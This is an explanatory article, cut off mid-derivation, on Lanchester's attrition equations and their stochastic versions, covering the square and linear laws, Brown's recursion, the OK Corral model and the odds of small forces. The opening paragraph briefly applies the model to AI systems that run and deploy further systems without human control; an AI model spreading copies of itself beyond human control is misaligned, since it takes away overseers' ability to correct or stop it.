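# Stochastic Lanchester models and the survival chances of small forces

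## What do Lanchester's equations say, and what do they leave out?

Lanchester models describe mathematically how two forces wear each other down. They track only the number of units left on each side and give a rule for how fast those numbers fall. A unit can be a soldier, a tank, a ship or an aircraft, and the loss of units to enemy action is usually called attrition. The original models date from the First World War and are deterministic, meaning that the same starting numbers always produce the same winner. In the later stochastic versions, every loss is a random event, so a smaller force sometimes wins, and mathematicians can calculate how often. The same approach applies to any small group under attack from a larger one, including a set of AI systems that run and deploy further systems without human control, which is a recent worry.

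In *Aircraft in Warfare*, Lanchester (1916), an English car and aircraft engineer, sought a numerical argument for the old military maxim that a commander should concentrate the whole force at one place. He had first published his equations in a magazine article in October 1914. In Russia, Osipov (1915) arrived at the same equations, apparently independently, in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*.

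### The square law

Suppose that every unit can shoot at any enemy unit, and that everyone takes aim. A side's losses in the next minute then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. They do not depend on how many of its own units are standing there. Write x for the number of units in the smaller force and y for the number in the larger one. Let a be the rate at which one unit of the smaller force kills, and b the rate for one unit of the larger force. The equations are

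dx/dt = −b·y

dy/dt = −a·x

where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, and the minus signs mean that both numbers fall.

Osipov worked through a case by hand in which 1,000 riflemen fight 800, and each man on either side removes 0.04 of an enemy per unit of time (one man every 25 units). In the first unit of time the larger side loses 32 men, which is 0.04 × 800, and the smaller side loses 40. In the second the losses are 30 and 39, which leaves 938 against 721. The ratio of the larger side to the smaller rises from 1.25 at the start to 1.30 after two units and 1.33 after three. The lead keeps growing because the side that loses fewer men has more rifles left to fire with.

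Finding the winner does not require going through all the steps, because one quantity stays the same throughout the battle. Take a very short time Δt. The larger force loses a·x·Δt units, so y² falls by about 2y times that, or 2a·xy·Δt. By the same reasoning x² falls by about 2b·xy·Δt. Multiply the first drop by b and the second by a, and they are equal. So b·y² and a·x² go down in step, and the difference between them,

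b·y² − a·x²,

keeps its starting value from the first shot to the last. (The word "about" disappears as Δt shrinks to zero.) Lanchester drew the argument as two squares, one for each force, which lose strips of equal area. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, draws out the consequence: a quantity that never changes sign allows only one of the two forces ever to reach zero. If it is positive at the start, the smaller force is the one that disappears.

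Dividing the conserved quantity by b gives y² − r·x², where r = a/b is the effectiveness ratio. This is the rate at which one unit of the smaller force kills, divided by the rate for one unit of the larger force. If r = 2, each unit of the smaller force kills twice as fast as an enemy unit. People call the result the square law because a force's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number.

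If 100 units fight 80 of equal quality, the conserved quantity is 10,000 − 6,400 = 3,600. When the smaller force is gone, x is zero, so y² is 3,600 and y is 60. The larger force has lost 40 units and destroyed 80.

To win, the smaller force needs r to exceed (y/x)², taken at the starting numbers. For 80 against 100, that means units more than 1.56 times as effective. A force with half the enemy's numbers needs units more than four times as effective, and *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that exactly four times produces only a stalemate. Lanchester used machine guns to explain why the requirement is so steep. If one machine-gunner does the damage of sixteen riflemen, replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 gunners, not the 63 who would match its firepower. The 250 gunners draw the fire that the enemy would otherwise spread over 1,000 men, so each lasts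 a quarter as long. With sixteen times the firepower for a quarter of the time, each gunner is worth four riflemen.

Under the square law, a small force inflicts almost no losses on a much larger one of equal quality. If ten units fight a hundred until the ten are destroyed, √(10,000 − 100) ≈ 99.5 of the hundred survive, so the ten destroy only about half a unit in total. Lanchester wrote of the "complete impotence of small forces in the presence of one of overwhelming power". He added that this holds in the open but not when the small force is concealed or dug in, because the larger force then cannot bring all its weapons to bear.

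A large force can also lose its advantage by splitting up. If 1,000 units fight the two halves of an equal enemy force of 1,000, one after the other, they destroy the first 500 and have 866 left, then destroy the second 500 and have 707 left.

### The linear law

Lanchester contrasted all this with fighting by sword and axe. In a line of hand-to-hand duels each man faces roughly one opponent, and any surplus men wait behind for their turn. The number of duels under way is the same for both sides, so the ratio of their losses is fixed at whatever the quality of the fighters makes it. For every unit that the smaller force loses, the larger force loses r units. The quantity that stays constant is now y − r·x, and strength is quality times numbers, with no square. A hundred against eighty equal fighters leaves twenty. (Lanchester conceded in a footnote that the last few men of the losing side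 will face more than one enemy each.)

Unaimed fire leads to the same law by a different route. When gunners shell an area without seeing their targets, each shell hits more often if more enemies are in the area. Losses on each side then depend on the product of the two numbers:

dx/dt = −b·x·y

dy/dt = −a·x·y

Dividing one equation by the other cancels the product xy, which appears in both, and again leaves a fixed ratio of losses. Later writers have kept this classification. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns one linear law to ancient cold-weapon combat, a second to modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

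| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fighting | Aimed fire, every unit can reach any enemy | One-on-one duels, or unaimed fire into an area |
| Constant during the battle | y² − r·x² | y − r·x |
| Smaller force wins if, at the start | r > (y/x)² | r > y/x |
| Survivors, 100 against 80, r = 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Survivors, 100 against 10, r = 1 | 99.5 | 90 |

Which side wins can depend on whether the linear or the square law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each worth sixteen riflemen, against 1,200 men with rifles. At long range, where both sides fire at an area, the linear law gives the gunners a strength of 1,600 to the riflemen's 1,200, and the gunners win with 25 men left. If the riflemen rush to close range, where both sides aim at individual men, the square law applies. Even if half the riflemen die on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000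 against the gunners' 160,000, and the riflemen win.

So a small, high-quality force does best where the linear law holds, and it can sometimes create those conditions. MacKay gives the example of tanks that spread out along the edge of a wood, where they can aim but the enemy has to fire blind. He also suggests that a heavily outnumbered force with far better weapons may be fighting a linear-law battle anyway, at least in the early stages, because it has plenty of targets and the larger force cannot use its numbers to advantage.

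### What is missing

Lanchester's equations deliberately simplify combat. Taylor's *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare* (1980), a standard reference, lists twenty shortcomings of the original equations, including constant kill rates, identical units and the absence of terrain, movement and reinforcements. Whether the equations still fit real battles is a separate question. For a small force's prospects, the most important shortcoming on Taylor's list is that the equations leave out chance.

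*Stochastic processes in a discrete model of ground combat* (McLennan-Smith et al., 2019) notes that the starting conditions determine the outcome in any deterministic model. If the units are of equal quality, the smaller force therefore always loses, whether it has 1 unit against 100 or 99 against 100. With 99 against 100, the square law leaves the larger force with 14 survivors. It is hard to believe that one extra unit could guarantee victory. The smaller side won ten of the 38 nineteenth- and early twentieth-century battles in Osipov's list, although better troops or better ground may explain those wins as easily as luck does.

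The equations also allow fractions of a unit. A result of 99.5 tanks makes sense as an average over many battles, but a single battle must end with a whole number of tanks. Rounding can change who wins when there are only five units, though it hardly matters with thousands.

Lanchester's equations give a strange result when the two sides are equal. If 100 units fight 100 equal units with Osipov's kill rate of 0.04, both sides lose half their numbers about every 17 units of time. After about 115 units of time, each side has one unit left, then half a unit, then a quarter. The battle never ends, and in the limit nobody is alive. But real units die whole, and if they die one at a time, a fight to the finish must leave at least one survivor. The equations can't be used to predict which side that survivor will be on.

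Lanchester himself wrote that a law based on averages does not hold rigidly once numbers become small. He also wrote that an evenly matched battle is unstable, because any advantage either side gains tends to grow. A few lucky kills early on can therefore give a force a victory that the averages rule out.

*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) attributes certain deficiencies of the standard model to its neglect of random fluctuations. Taylor finds that the deterministic equations approximate the expected course of a random battle well unless the numbers are small, as they are for a small force. For example, when three units fight two equally effective ones, the three are certain to win under the square law, with 2.2 survivors. In the random version described in *Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (2024), the two win 9 times in 40.

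### Some ideas from probability

Chance can be put back into the equations by treating each kill as a random event with a rate. Osipov's rifleman removed 0.04 of a man per unit of time. If the unit is a minute, the random version gives him a rate of 0.04 per minute of removing one whole man. His chance of a kill in any short stretch of time is the rate multiplied by the length of the stretch, so in one second it is 0.04/60, or about 1 in 1,500. That chance stays the same however long he has been firing without success, so mathematicians call the wait for a kill memoryless. The wait averages 1/0.04 = 25 minutes but varies widely. The chance of no kill within t minutes is e^(−0.04t), which is 37% after 25 minutes and 14% after 50.

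Rates of separate events add, so eighty such riflemen have a combined rate of 3.2 kills per minute, or about one every 19 seconds. When either of two random events could happen first, each one's probability of doing so is proportional to its rate. If one has a rate of 3 and the other a rate of 1, the faster one happens first three times in four.

A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, a player's next square depends only on the present square and the roll of the die. Kingman (2002), in *Stochastic aspects of Lanchester's theory of warfare*, modelled a battle as a Markov chain whose state is the number of fighters left on each side, such as (100, 80).

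The last square of the board is an absorbing state, which is a state the process cannot leave. In a battle without reinforcements, the absorbing states are those in which one side has no units. A population that can breed or copy itself may recover from a single member but not from zero, so its absorbing state is extinction. Asking who wins or survives then means asking which absorbing state the process reaches, and with what probability.

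The remaining idea is how much a sum of random events varies. If you toss 100 fair coins, the average number of heads is 50, but the actual number varies. The standard deviation is the usual measure of this variation, and the result lies within one standard deviation of the average about two times in three. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, and the variances of independent events add up. One coin has a variance of 1/4, so 100 coins have a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. With 10,000 coins, the average is a hundred times larger, but the standard deviation is only ten times larger, at 50. The standard deviation is therefore 32% of the average for 10 coins, 10% for 100 and 1% for 10,000.

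This holds only if the coins fall independently. If a single toss decides all ten thousand, the result is ten thousand heads or none, and adding more coins doesn't make the share of heads any more predictable.

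## How is a battle turned into a random process?

In a random battle the state is a pair (x, y), the number of units left in the smaller force and the number left in the larger. From (80, 100) the state changes to (80, 99) if the larger force loses the next unit, or to (79, 100) if the smaller force does. If these are Osipov's riflemen, the 80 have a combined rate of 3.2 kills per minute and the 100 have a rate of 4. The next loss comes after about eight seconds on average, and it falls on the larger force with probability 3.2/7.2, or 4/9. The rates then change to match the new numbers, and the following loss is determined in the same way.

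Klemm (1980), in *A Further Comparison of Deterministic and Stochastic Lanchester-Type Combat Models*, explains that this Markov chain assumes memoryless kills, no two losses at the same instant, and no deaths after the battle ends. Klemm adds that the kill rates, the enemy's starting number, or the point at which a side gives up could also be random. A random kill rate affects every unit of a force at once and has quite different consequences, so for now only the timing of each loss is random.

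Calculating how long the battle lasts requires tracking time, which Klemm did by solving a large set of differential equations numerically. The winner depends only on the order of the losses, so multiplying both sides' kill rates by the same factor doesn't change either side's chance of winning. If everybody fired half as fast, the eight seconds would become sixteen, but the four-in-nine chance would stay the same.

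The memoryless assumption works well when most shots miss. Williams (1963) showed in *Stochastic Duels--II* that as the chance of a hit shrinks towards zero, the wait for a kill becomes memoryless however the shots are spaced. The error is larger when the shooters are accurate. In one of Williams's examples, one marksman fires twice as fast as the other, each shot has a two-in-three chance of killing, and the gaps between shots are more regular than memoryless ones. The faster marksman wins 72% of the time, but the memoryless model gives 67%, so in this duel it overstates the weaker side's chances.

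### Brown's recursion

Write P(x, y) for the probability that the smaller force wins from the state (x, y), and A for the probability that the next loss falls on the larger force. Brown (1963), in *Theory of Combat*, showed that

P(x, y) = A·P(x, y−1) + (1−A)·P(x−1, y)

with P(x, 0) = 1 and P(0, y) = 0. The first term covers the case where the larger force loses the next unit, and the second the case where the smaller force does. The two conditions at the end say that a force with no enemies left has won and a force with no units left has lost.

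The kind of fighting affects the model only through A. Under the square law, the two kill rates are a·x and b·y, so A = r·x/(r·x + y), where r is the effectiveness ratio. Under the linear law, the product x·y cancels, so A is the constant r/(r+1) for both duels and unaimed fire.

Two against three, with equal units and the square law, takes five short steps:

P(1, 1) = 1/2

P(1, 2) = 1/3 × P(1, 1) = 1/6

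P(1, 3) = 1/4 × P(1, 2) = 1/24

P(2, 2) = 1/2, because the sides are identical

P(2, 3) = 2/5 × P(2, 2) + 3/5 × P(1, 3) = 1/5 + 1/40 = 9/40

So the two win 22.5% of the time.

For the linear law, Williams pictured two columns of men meeting head-on in a narrow defile, where only the leading man of each column can fight. If the smaller force wins each duel with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, it needs y wins before its own x-th defeat. Adding up the possible numbers of defeats along the way, which run from v = 0 to x − 1, gives

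P(x, y) = p^y × Σ C(y+v−1, v)·q^v

where C(y+v−1, v) is the number of orders in which the v defeats can occur. For two against three this is p³(1 + 3q), which equals 5/16 when p is a half. The same number comes from tossing four coins and asking for at least three heads.

| Equal units | Smaller force wins, square law | Smaller force wins, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
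| 2 against 3 | 0.225 | 0.3125 |
| 3 against 4 | 0.260 | 0.344 |

### Why the square law is harder on the underdog

Part of the explanation is that the three fire more shots than the two, so the first loss falls on the two with probability 3/5 rather than 1/2.

The losses in a battle of two against three can come in ten different orders, and the two win in four of them. In one of these four, they kill all three enemies without a loss. This outcome has probability 1/8, or 12.5%, under the linear law and 2/5 × 2/4 × 2/3, or 13.3%, under the square law. It is slightly more likely under the square law because, although the two have less than an even chance of making the first kill, that kill leaves two on each side, and after the second kill they outnumber the remaining enemy.

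In the other three orders, the two lose a man but still win. These orders have a combined probability of 18.8% under the linear law and only 9.2% under the square law, so the underdog's whole disadvantage relative to the linear law comes from battles in which it must recover from a loss. The survivor of a pair has half the pair's firepower and draws all of the enemy's fire, whereas in a defile he would face the next opponent on the same terms as before.

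A battle of three against four follows the same pattern. The smaller force is more likely to win without losses under the square law than under the linear law (9.6% compared with 6.3%), but much less likely to win with losses (16.4% compared with 28.1%). The square law amplifies the lead of whichever side is ahead, and the larger force starts ahead.

Recoveries also depend on whether the losing side fights on. *Discrete Lanchester attrition models*, which describes the forces as fleets of battleships, includes a version in which a fleet surrenders as soon as it is two ships behind, and gives an exact formula for the chance that a fleet starting one ship behind wins under this rule. The rule lowers the chance that two ships beat three to 20%, because it removes the small chance that one ship beats three. The effect is larger for bigger fleets, and eight ships beat nine in 33.8% of fights to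 the finish but in 23.5% with the surrender rule. Under that rule, a fleet that starts one ship behind always has less than a 25% chance of winning, however large it is.

### A lone fighter

A single unit can't recover from a loss, so it has only one way to win. It has to get every kill before anyone kills it. Against n equal enemies under the square law, the chance of getting the first kill is 1/(n+1), the chance of getting the next is 1/n, and so on down to 1/2 against the last enemy. The product is

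P(1, n) = 1/(n+1)!

where the exclamation mark stands for the factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to n+1. Under the linear law every duel is an even one, and the chance is 1/2^n.

The results of the two formulas diverge quickly as the number of enemies grows. Against two enemies, the lone fighter has a one in six chance of winning under the square law and one in four under the linear law. Against five, the chances are one in 720 and one in 32, and against ten, about one in 40 million and one in 1,024. A person facing ten enemies is therefore nearly 40,000 times as likely to win when holding a doorway, where enemies can only come through one at a time, as in an open field.

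Against five opponents, adding a second fighter to a side of one raises its chance of winning about seventeenfold under the square law, to 2.4%. Under the linear law, the chance rises from 3.1% to 10.9%, a factor of 3.5. In both cases the smaller side is still very likely to lose.

### Adding quality

Suppose now that the lone fighter is ten times as effective as each of five enemies, so r = 10. The deterministic square law compares 10 with 5² = 25 and gives the battle to the five. In the random version the lone fighter's chance of getting the next kill, with k enemies left, is r/(r+k). Its chance of winning is the product for k = 5 down to 1:

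10/15 × 10/14 × 10/13 × 10/12 × 10/11 ≈ 0.28

The certain loser wins more than a quarter of the time. The table gives the chances for other values of r.

| Effectiveness ratio r | One against five, square law | One against five, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 28% | 62% |
| 25 | 57% | 82% |
| 100 | 86% | 95% |

The lone fighter's true chance of winning is 57% at r = 25, where the deterministic square law predicts an exact tie, and it is even at r ≈ 20. The difference arises because a single unit in Lanchester's equations begins to wear away as soon as the battle starts, so it fires at half strength when it is half destroyed, while a real unit fires at full strength until it dies. The five enemies also benefit from firing at full strength until they die, but less, because the error from allowing fractions of a unit is smaller relative to a larger force.

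The linear law predicts a tie at r = 5, but the lone fighter wins only 40% of the time there. Williams proved that, if the supply of enemies never ran out, a force of x units under the linear law would kill r·x of them on average before its last unit fell. This matches Lanchester's exchange rate exactly, even for one unit. But the number of kills varies a lot. A lone fighter with r = 5 kills five enemies on average, but a few very long winning streaks raise that average, and more often than not the fighter dies before the fifth kill.

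Chance also makes a strong unit fighting alone less likely to win, because one lucky shot can kill it early. A fighter with r = 100 has four times the strength needed to win under the deterministic square law, yet it loses to the five about one time in seven. It needs r ≈ 140 for a 90% chance of winning.

With a few more units on each side, the results are less extreme. In an example from *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019), eight units face twelve that are half as effective. The twelve are slightly stronger by the square law (144 against 128), but the eight win 42.5% of the time.

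### The OK Corral

Researchers have found the exact solution for the square law several times. Brown's 1963 paper gave it along with the solution for the linear law, and Klemm credits Brown with a 1955 result that also covers the timing of losses. Williams acknowledged in his report that he had rederived Brown's formula for the probability of winning without knowing of it. D. G. Smith published a solution in 1965. All this was military operations research, a field with a large literature on Lanchester's equations. A 1995 Swedish bibliography by Wrigge, Fransen and Wigg, *The Lanchester Theory of Combat and Some Related Subjects*, has about 700 entries.

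Pure mathematicians came to the same Markov chain independently. Williams and McIlroy (1998; a different Williams), in *The OK Corral and the Power of the Law*, imagined two lines of gunmen facing each other. Each gunman is a "hopeless shot" who keeps firing until he dies or has no enemies left. If one side has m gunmen and the other has n, the side with m fires the next successful shot with probability m/(m+n). This is the square law with r = 1. The name refers to a gunfight on October 26, 1881, between four lawmen and five outlaws, according to *A random walk among random graphs* (2024). If all nine had been equally good shots, the model would have given the lawmen a 28.5% chance of winning.

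Williams and McIlroy knew that Lanchester's equations were the deterministic counterpart of their model. They wanted to know how many gunmen survive on average when the gangs start equal, a number that depends on the gangs' initial size in an unexpected way. Kingman (1999), in *Martingales in the OK Corral*, remarked that the model was interesting because of this curiosity "rather than any application to real gunfights".

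Kingman's paper also replaces Lanchester's constant, which is x² − y² for equal units, with x(x+1) − y(y+1) in the random version. This quantity changes with each loss, but its average stays at its starting value. For two against three, it starts at 6 − 12 = −6. The three win without a loss 45% of the time, which gives −12, and the two win without a loss 13.3% of the time, which gives +6. When the remaining outcomes are included, the average is exactly −6.

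In 2002 Kingman studied a general random version of Lanchester's battle, without citing Brown or Smith. Kingman and Volkov (2003), in *Solution to the OK Corral Model via Decoupling of Friedman's Urn*, then found an exact formula for the number of survivors of a gunfight between equal gangs. It contained a mistake, which they corrected sixteen years later. Kuba and Panholzer (2011), in *On death processes and urn models*, point out that W. Stadje had solved a more general problem in 1998, apparently unnoticed by the others. *On Sampling without replacement and OK-Corral urn models* (2010) treats the version with unequal fire power, which reintroduces Lanchester's r. Kearney and Martin later connected the two lines of work and said that Brown and Smith deserved credit for solving the OK Corral model decades before it had that name.

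### Splitting the battle into two separate processes

The battle is hard to analyse because each side's losses depend on the other side's numbers. Kingman and Volkov avoided this difficulty by relating the gunfight to a problem about drawing balls from an urn, run in reverse. Kuba and Panholzer used a more direct version, and Kearney and Martin applied it to forces whose strength depends on their numbers in almost any way.

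Let f(k) be the strength of k units of the smaller force and g(k) the strength of k units of the larger. Under the square law, f(k) = r·k and g(k) = k, where r is the strength of one unit of the smaller force relative to one unit of the larger. When the smaller force has x units left and the larger has y, the next loss falls on the larger force with probability f(x)/(f(x) + g(y)).

Now suppose two populations lose members one at a time, independently of each other. The first starts with x members, and when it has k left, the wait for its next loss is memoryless and averages f(k). The second starts with y members and follows the same rule, with g(k) in place of f(k). A stronger population therefore loses members more slowly.

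At the start, the first population loses members at a rate of 1/f(x) and the second at a rate of 1/g(y). The chance that the second loses a member first is its share of the total rate:

(1/g(y)) / (1/f(x) + 1/g(y)) = f(x)/(f(x) + g(y))

This is the same probability as in the battle. Because the waiting times are memoryless, the other population's wait effectively starts afresh after each loss, so the probabilities also match at every later step. The times are fictitious, but any given order of losses has the same probability as in the battle. The winner of the battle corresponds to the population that lasts longer.

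This turns a fight between two forces into a comparison of two independent lifetimes. For two against three, the smaller population takes an average of 2 units of time to lose its first member and 1 more to lose its second, so it lasts 3 units on average. The larger population takes an average of 3, 2 and then 1 units to lose its members, so it lasts 6. The smaller population outlasts the larger 22.5% of the time.

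The calculation is especially simple for a lone fighter, whose side has a single wait, averaging r, that must outlast the other side's waits one after another. It outlasts a wait averaging k with probability r/(r+k), and multiplying these probabilities gives the formula used above.

For more than one fighter, the chance that the first population still has members at time t is a weighted sum of x terms, e^(−t/f(1)), e^(−t/f(2)) and so on. Averaging each of these over the random time at which the second population dies out turns it into a product. The result is the general solution in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*:

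P(x, y) = Σ w(j) × Π f(j)/(f(j) + g(k))

where the sum Σ runs over j from 1 to x, the product Π runs over k from 1 to y, and the weight w(j) is the product of f(j)/(f(j) − f(i)) over every i from 1 to x except j itself.

Each product in the formula is a lone fighter's chance of beating the whole larger force. In the first product the fighter has the strength of one unit, in the second the combined strength of two, and so on. The weights add up to one, but some are negative. For two against three with equal units, the weights are −1 and 2. A lone fighter of strength 1 beats three with probability 1/24, and one of strength 2 does so with probability 2/15. The smaller force therefore wins with probability 2 × 2/15 − 1/24 = 9/40, as before.

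The formula works only if strength rises with every added unit. Under the linear law it doesn't, so calculating the weights would require dividing by zero, and the formula from Williams's defile applies instead.

The negative weights make the sum hard to compute accurately for larger forces. In a battle of twenty against twenty equal units, the biggest terms are around 200,000, and they have to cancel to leave exactly one half. Williams complained in 1963 that most of the significant figures disappear in the subtraction, so the calculation needs an inordinate number of decimal places. As an example of an exact answer, Kingman and Volkov printed the probability that five gunmen survive a fight of twenty against twenty. It is a fraction with more than forty digits in both the numerator and the denominator, and it comes to about 5.4%.

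Brown's recursion never subtracts, so it keeps its accuracy. It is slow by hand, and Williams noted that the computing time rose quickly with the size of the forces. A battle of a thousand against a thousand takes a million short steps, which a modern computer finishes almost at once.

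## How fast does the underdog's chance shrink as forces grow?

The two imaginary populations, whose lifetimes decide who wins, are more useful than Brown's recursion for explaining how the smaller force's chance depends on the size of the battle. The recursion gives the chance for one pair of starting numbers at a time, and even a long list of results doesn't explain the pattern. Each lifetime, however, is a sum of separate waits, and sums of many random amounts behave predictably.

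### The normal approximation

The sum of many independent random amounts approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, as long as no single amount dominates the total. This result, the central limit theorem, holds almost regardless of how the individual amounts vary. Φ(θ) is the share of the area under this curve that lies below the point θ standard deviations above the average. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is 16%, Φ(−2) is 2.3% and Φ(−3) is 0.13%.

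With equal units under the square law, the smaller population's waits average x, then x − 1, and so on down to 1, so its lifetime averages 1 + 2 + … + x, which is close to x²/2. A memoryless wait has a standard deviation equal to its average, so a wait that averages k has a variance of k². These variances add up to 1² + 2² + … + x², which is close to x³/3. The larger population's lifetime averages about y²/2, with a variance of about y³/3.

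The smaller force wins if its population outlasts the other, which means that the difference between the lifetimes is positive. That difference averages (x² − y²)/2. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, since luck on either side can change the result. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

θ = ((x² − y²)/2) / √((x³ + y³)/3)

and the smaller force's chance of winning is approximately Φ(θ).

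Under the linear law every wait averages 1, so the lifetimes have averages of x and y and variances of x and y, and

θ = (x − y) / √(x + y).

In both formulas the numerator is the difference between Lanchester's two strengths (halved, for the square law), and its sign shows which side he would have predicted to win. The denominator measures the luck he left out. If the smaller force's units have an effectiveness ratio of r, its waits become r times as long. For the square law, this changes x² to r·x² in the numerator and x³ to r²·x³ in the denominator. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* derives the approximation this way for a wide class of strength functions, with these two laws as special cases.

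### Luck grows with the square root of numbers

Here are the chances of a force whose equally good enemy is 10% larger.

| Forces | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 11 | 35% | 41% |
| 100 against 110 | 12% | 25% |
| 1,000 against 1,100 | 0.008% | 1.5% |

The proportions are the same in every row, so the three battles are scaled copies of one another in Lanchester's equations. But under the square law, the underdog's chance falls from reasonable to about one in 12,000 as the forces grow. With 100 against 110, the average lifetimes differ by 1,050 and the standard deviation is about 880. Making both forces ten times larger multiplies the difference by 100 but the standard deviation by only about 32, so θ is multiplied by √10, or about 3.2, and goes from −1.2 to −3.8. Under the linear law, the difference grows tenfold and the standard deviation 3.2-fold, so θ is also multiplied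 by √10.

The shortfall in units that luck can make up for therefore grows with the square root of the size of the forces, rather than staying a fixed percentage of it. Kingman proved this in 1999 for equal units under the square law. If the gap is comparable with the square root of the total number of fighters, the smaller side's chance approaches Φ(−√3 × gap/√total) as the forces grow. The formula for θ reduces to the same expression when x and y are close.

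*Discrete Lanchester attrition models* asks how large a numerical advantage a fleet needs to win with a given probability, and says that results for large fleets would be interesting. Kingman's theorem gives such a result: for a 90% chance of winning, the larger side needs a lead of about 0.74 times the square root of the two sides' combined size. The next table shows this from the perspective of the smaller side, which then has a 10% chance.

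| Smaller force | Deficit that leaves it a 10% chance | As a share of its size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or 4 | 36% |
| 100 | 11 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 105 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,050 | 0.1% |

Kingman noted that a gang has a better than 99.97% chance of winning once its lead exceeds twice the square root of the total number of gunmen. A thousand gunmen are therefore practically certain to lose to 1,092 equally good ones.

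The linear-law formula is the same as Kingman's formula for the square law, but without the √3. For large forces of nearly equal size, fighting in the open instead of in a defile therefore hurts the underdog as much as making its deficit 1.73 times as large. A deficit of 10 in the open is about as bad as a deficit of 17 in the defile. The two laws gave similar chances in battles of a few units, but this factor makes a big difference far out on the bell curve, as the bottom row of the first table shows.

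Luck makes up for a shortfall in quality to the same limited extent. Suppose a force with half the enemy's numbers has r = 3 but needs r = 4 for an even fight under the square law. Ten such units against twenty win roughly a quarter of the time, a hundred against two hundred win about 2% of the time, and a thousand against two thousand practically never win. All of these figures assume that luck affects each unit separately. This assumption matters because luck that affects a whole force at once does not average out as numbers grow.

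### When the approximation fails

The approximation often works for small forces, even though the central limit theorem is about large numbers. When 12 units fight 10 equal ones, the exact chance that the 12 win is 76.8%, and the approximation gives 77%. When 8 units fight 12 that are half as effective, the exact chance that the 8 win is 42.5%, and the approximation is a percentage point or two too low. The approximation is very inaccurate when the forces are very unequal. The exact chances below, for a small force fighting nine equal enemies under the square law, come from the table and formulas in *Discrete Lanchester attrition models*.

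| Units against nine | Exact chance | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 7 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.5% |

For eight units against nine, the error is too small to show. The estimate is one and a half times the true chance for five units, twelve times for three, and nearly 19,000 times for one.

The approximation overstates the lone fighter's chance because it allows the larger population to have a negative lifetime. It treats that lifetime as a bell curve with a mean of 40.5 and a standard deviation of 15.6, which puts about 0.5% of the curve's area below zero. Nearly all of the lone fighter's supposed half-percent chance comes from this impossible part of the curve. For the real larger population to die out early, all nine of its waits have to be short, which is far less likely.

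The approximation can also fail even when Lanchester's model predicts a tie. The theorem requires that no single term dominate the sum, but a lone fighter's lifetime consists of one wait. For one fighter with r = 25 against five enemies, θ is exactly zero and the approximation gives 50%, whereas the true chance is 57%.

So the approximation works for forces of comparable size, and for a handful of units against many it is better to use the recursion or an exact formula. Hankin's formula for two units against n equal enemies is

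P(2, n) = (2^(n+2) − n − 2)/(n+2)!

Because of the factorial in the denominator, each added enemy cuts the chance by a larger factor than the one before. Going from 9 enemies to 10 cuts the pair's chance to about a sixth of its previous value, and going from 19 to 20 cuts it to about an eleventh. The square-root rule no longer applies when a small force stays small while its enemy grows, and the small force's chances are then much worse than the bell-curve estimate.

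### Most upsets happen early

If all units are equal in quality, the smaller force can't win without first drawing level, because losses come one at a time and the gap between the sides changes by one at each step. Once they are level, each side has an even chance of winning, so the probability that the sides are ever level is exactly twice the probability of an upset. Kearney and Martin point out that the same relation holds approximately for large forces of unequal quality, where being level means having equal strength.

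When 100 fight 110, the upset chance of 12% means that the sides draw level in about 23% of battles. In the other 77%, the larger force leads throughout, compared with only about 29% when 10 fight 11.

Most of the luck in a close battle under the square law happens early, when each loss has the largest effect. The balance of the battle is the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers, and one loss changes a side's square by about twice the number of units on that side. The first loss in a battle of 100 against 110 therefore moves the balance by about 200, while a loss at 10 against 11 moves it by about 20. Williams and McIlroy worked out that, in a close battle, each loss contributes a variance of roughly the square of the total number of fighters still standing. Adding up these contributions shows that the variance still to come is about a third of the cube of that number.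 When half of all the fighters have fallen, only (1/2)³, or one-eighth, of the original variance is still to come.

An underdog in open combat needs its good luck early, while both forces are still large. The bell curve implies that when a force of 100 draws level with a force of 110, it does so before half of all the fighters have fallen in about 87% of cases. In a battle that starts even, the side that is ahead at the halfway point wins about 88% of the time. Under the linear law, that side wins only 75% of the time, because every loss counts the same and half of the random variation is still to come.

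Underdogs that win also tend to have few units left. When the 100 beat the 110, they have about 27 units left on average, compared with about 47 for the 110 when they win, which is close to Lanchester's figure of 46.

### How many survive an even battle

Lanchester's equations leave no survivors when the forces are equal, but in the random version the winner has more units left than you might expect. If each side starts with x units, the winner has on average about

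1.05 × x^(3/4)

left. For 100 against 100 this gives 33 survivors, for 10,000 against 10,000 it gives 1,050, and for a million against a million it gives 33,000. As a share of one side's original force, that is 33%, 10.5% and 3.3%. The linear law leaves fewer. After 100 against 100 in a defile, the winning column has about 11 men left.

Williams and McIlroy first noticed the three-quarter power in simulations. For 8,192 gunmen on each side, they computed an average of 904.4 survivors, and the formula gives 904.7. They called this accuracy astonishing because their argument for the formula replaced the true end of the battle with a much simpler boundary. Kingman's 1999 paper proved the result.

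Turner (2007), in *Convergence of Markov processes near saddle fixed points*, gives an explanation that follows the battle through time. Measure time in units of one fighter's average wait for a kill, which is 25 of Osipov's time units. At first, both sides follow Lanchester's curve closely, and each has about x·e^(−t) fighters left at time t. Meanwhile the early fighting has given one side a small lead by luck, of the order of √x. Under the square law a lead feeds on itself, so this one grows in proportion to e^t. The battle ends when the lead is as large as everything that remains, since the losing side then has nobody left. Leaving out constant factors, this happens when

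√x·e^t = x·e^(−t)

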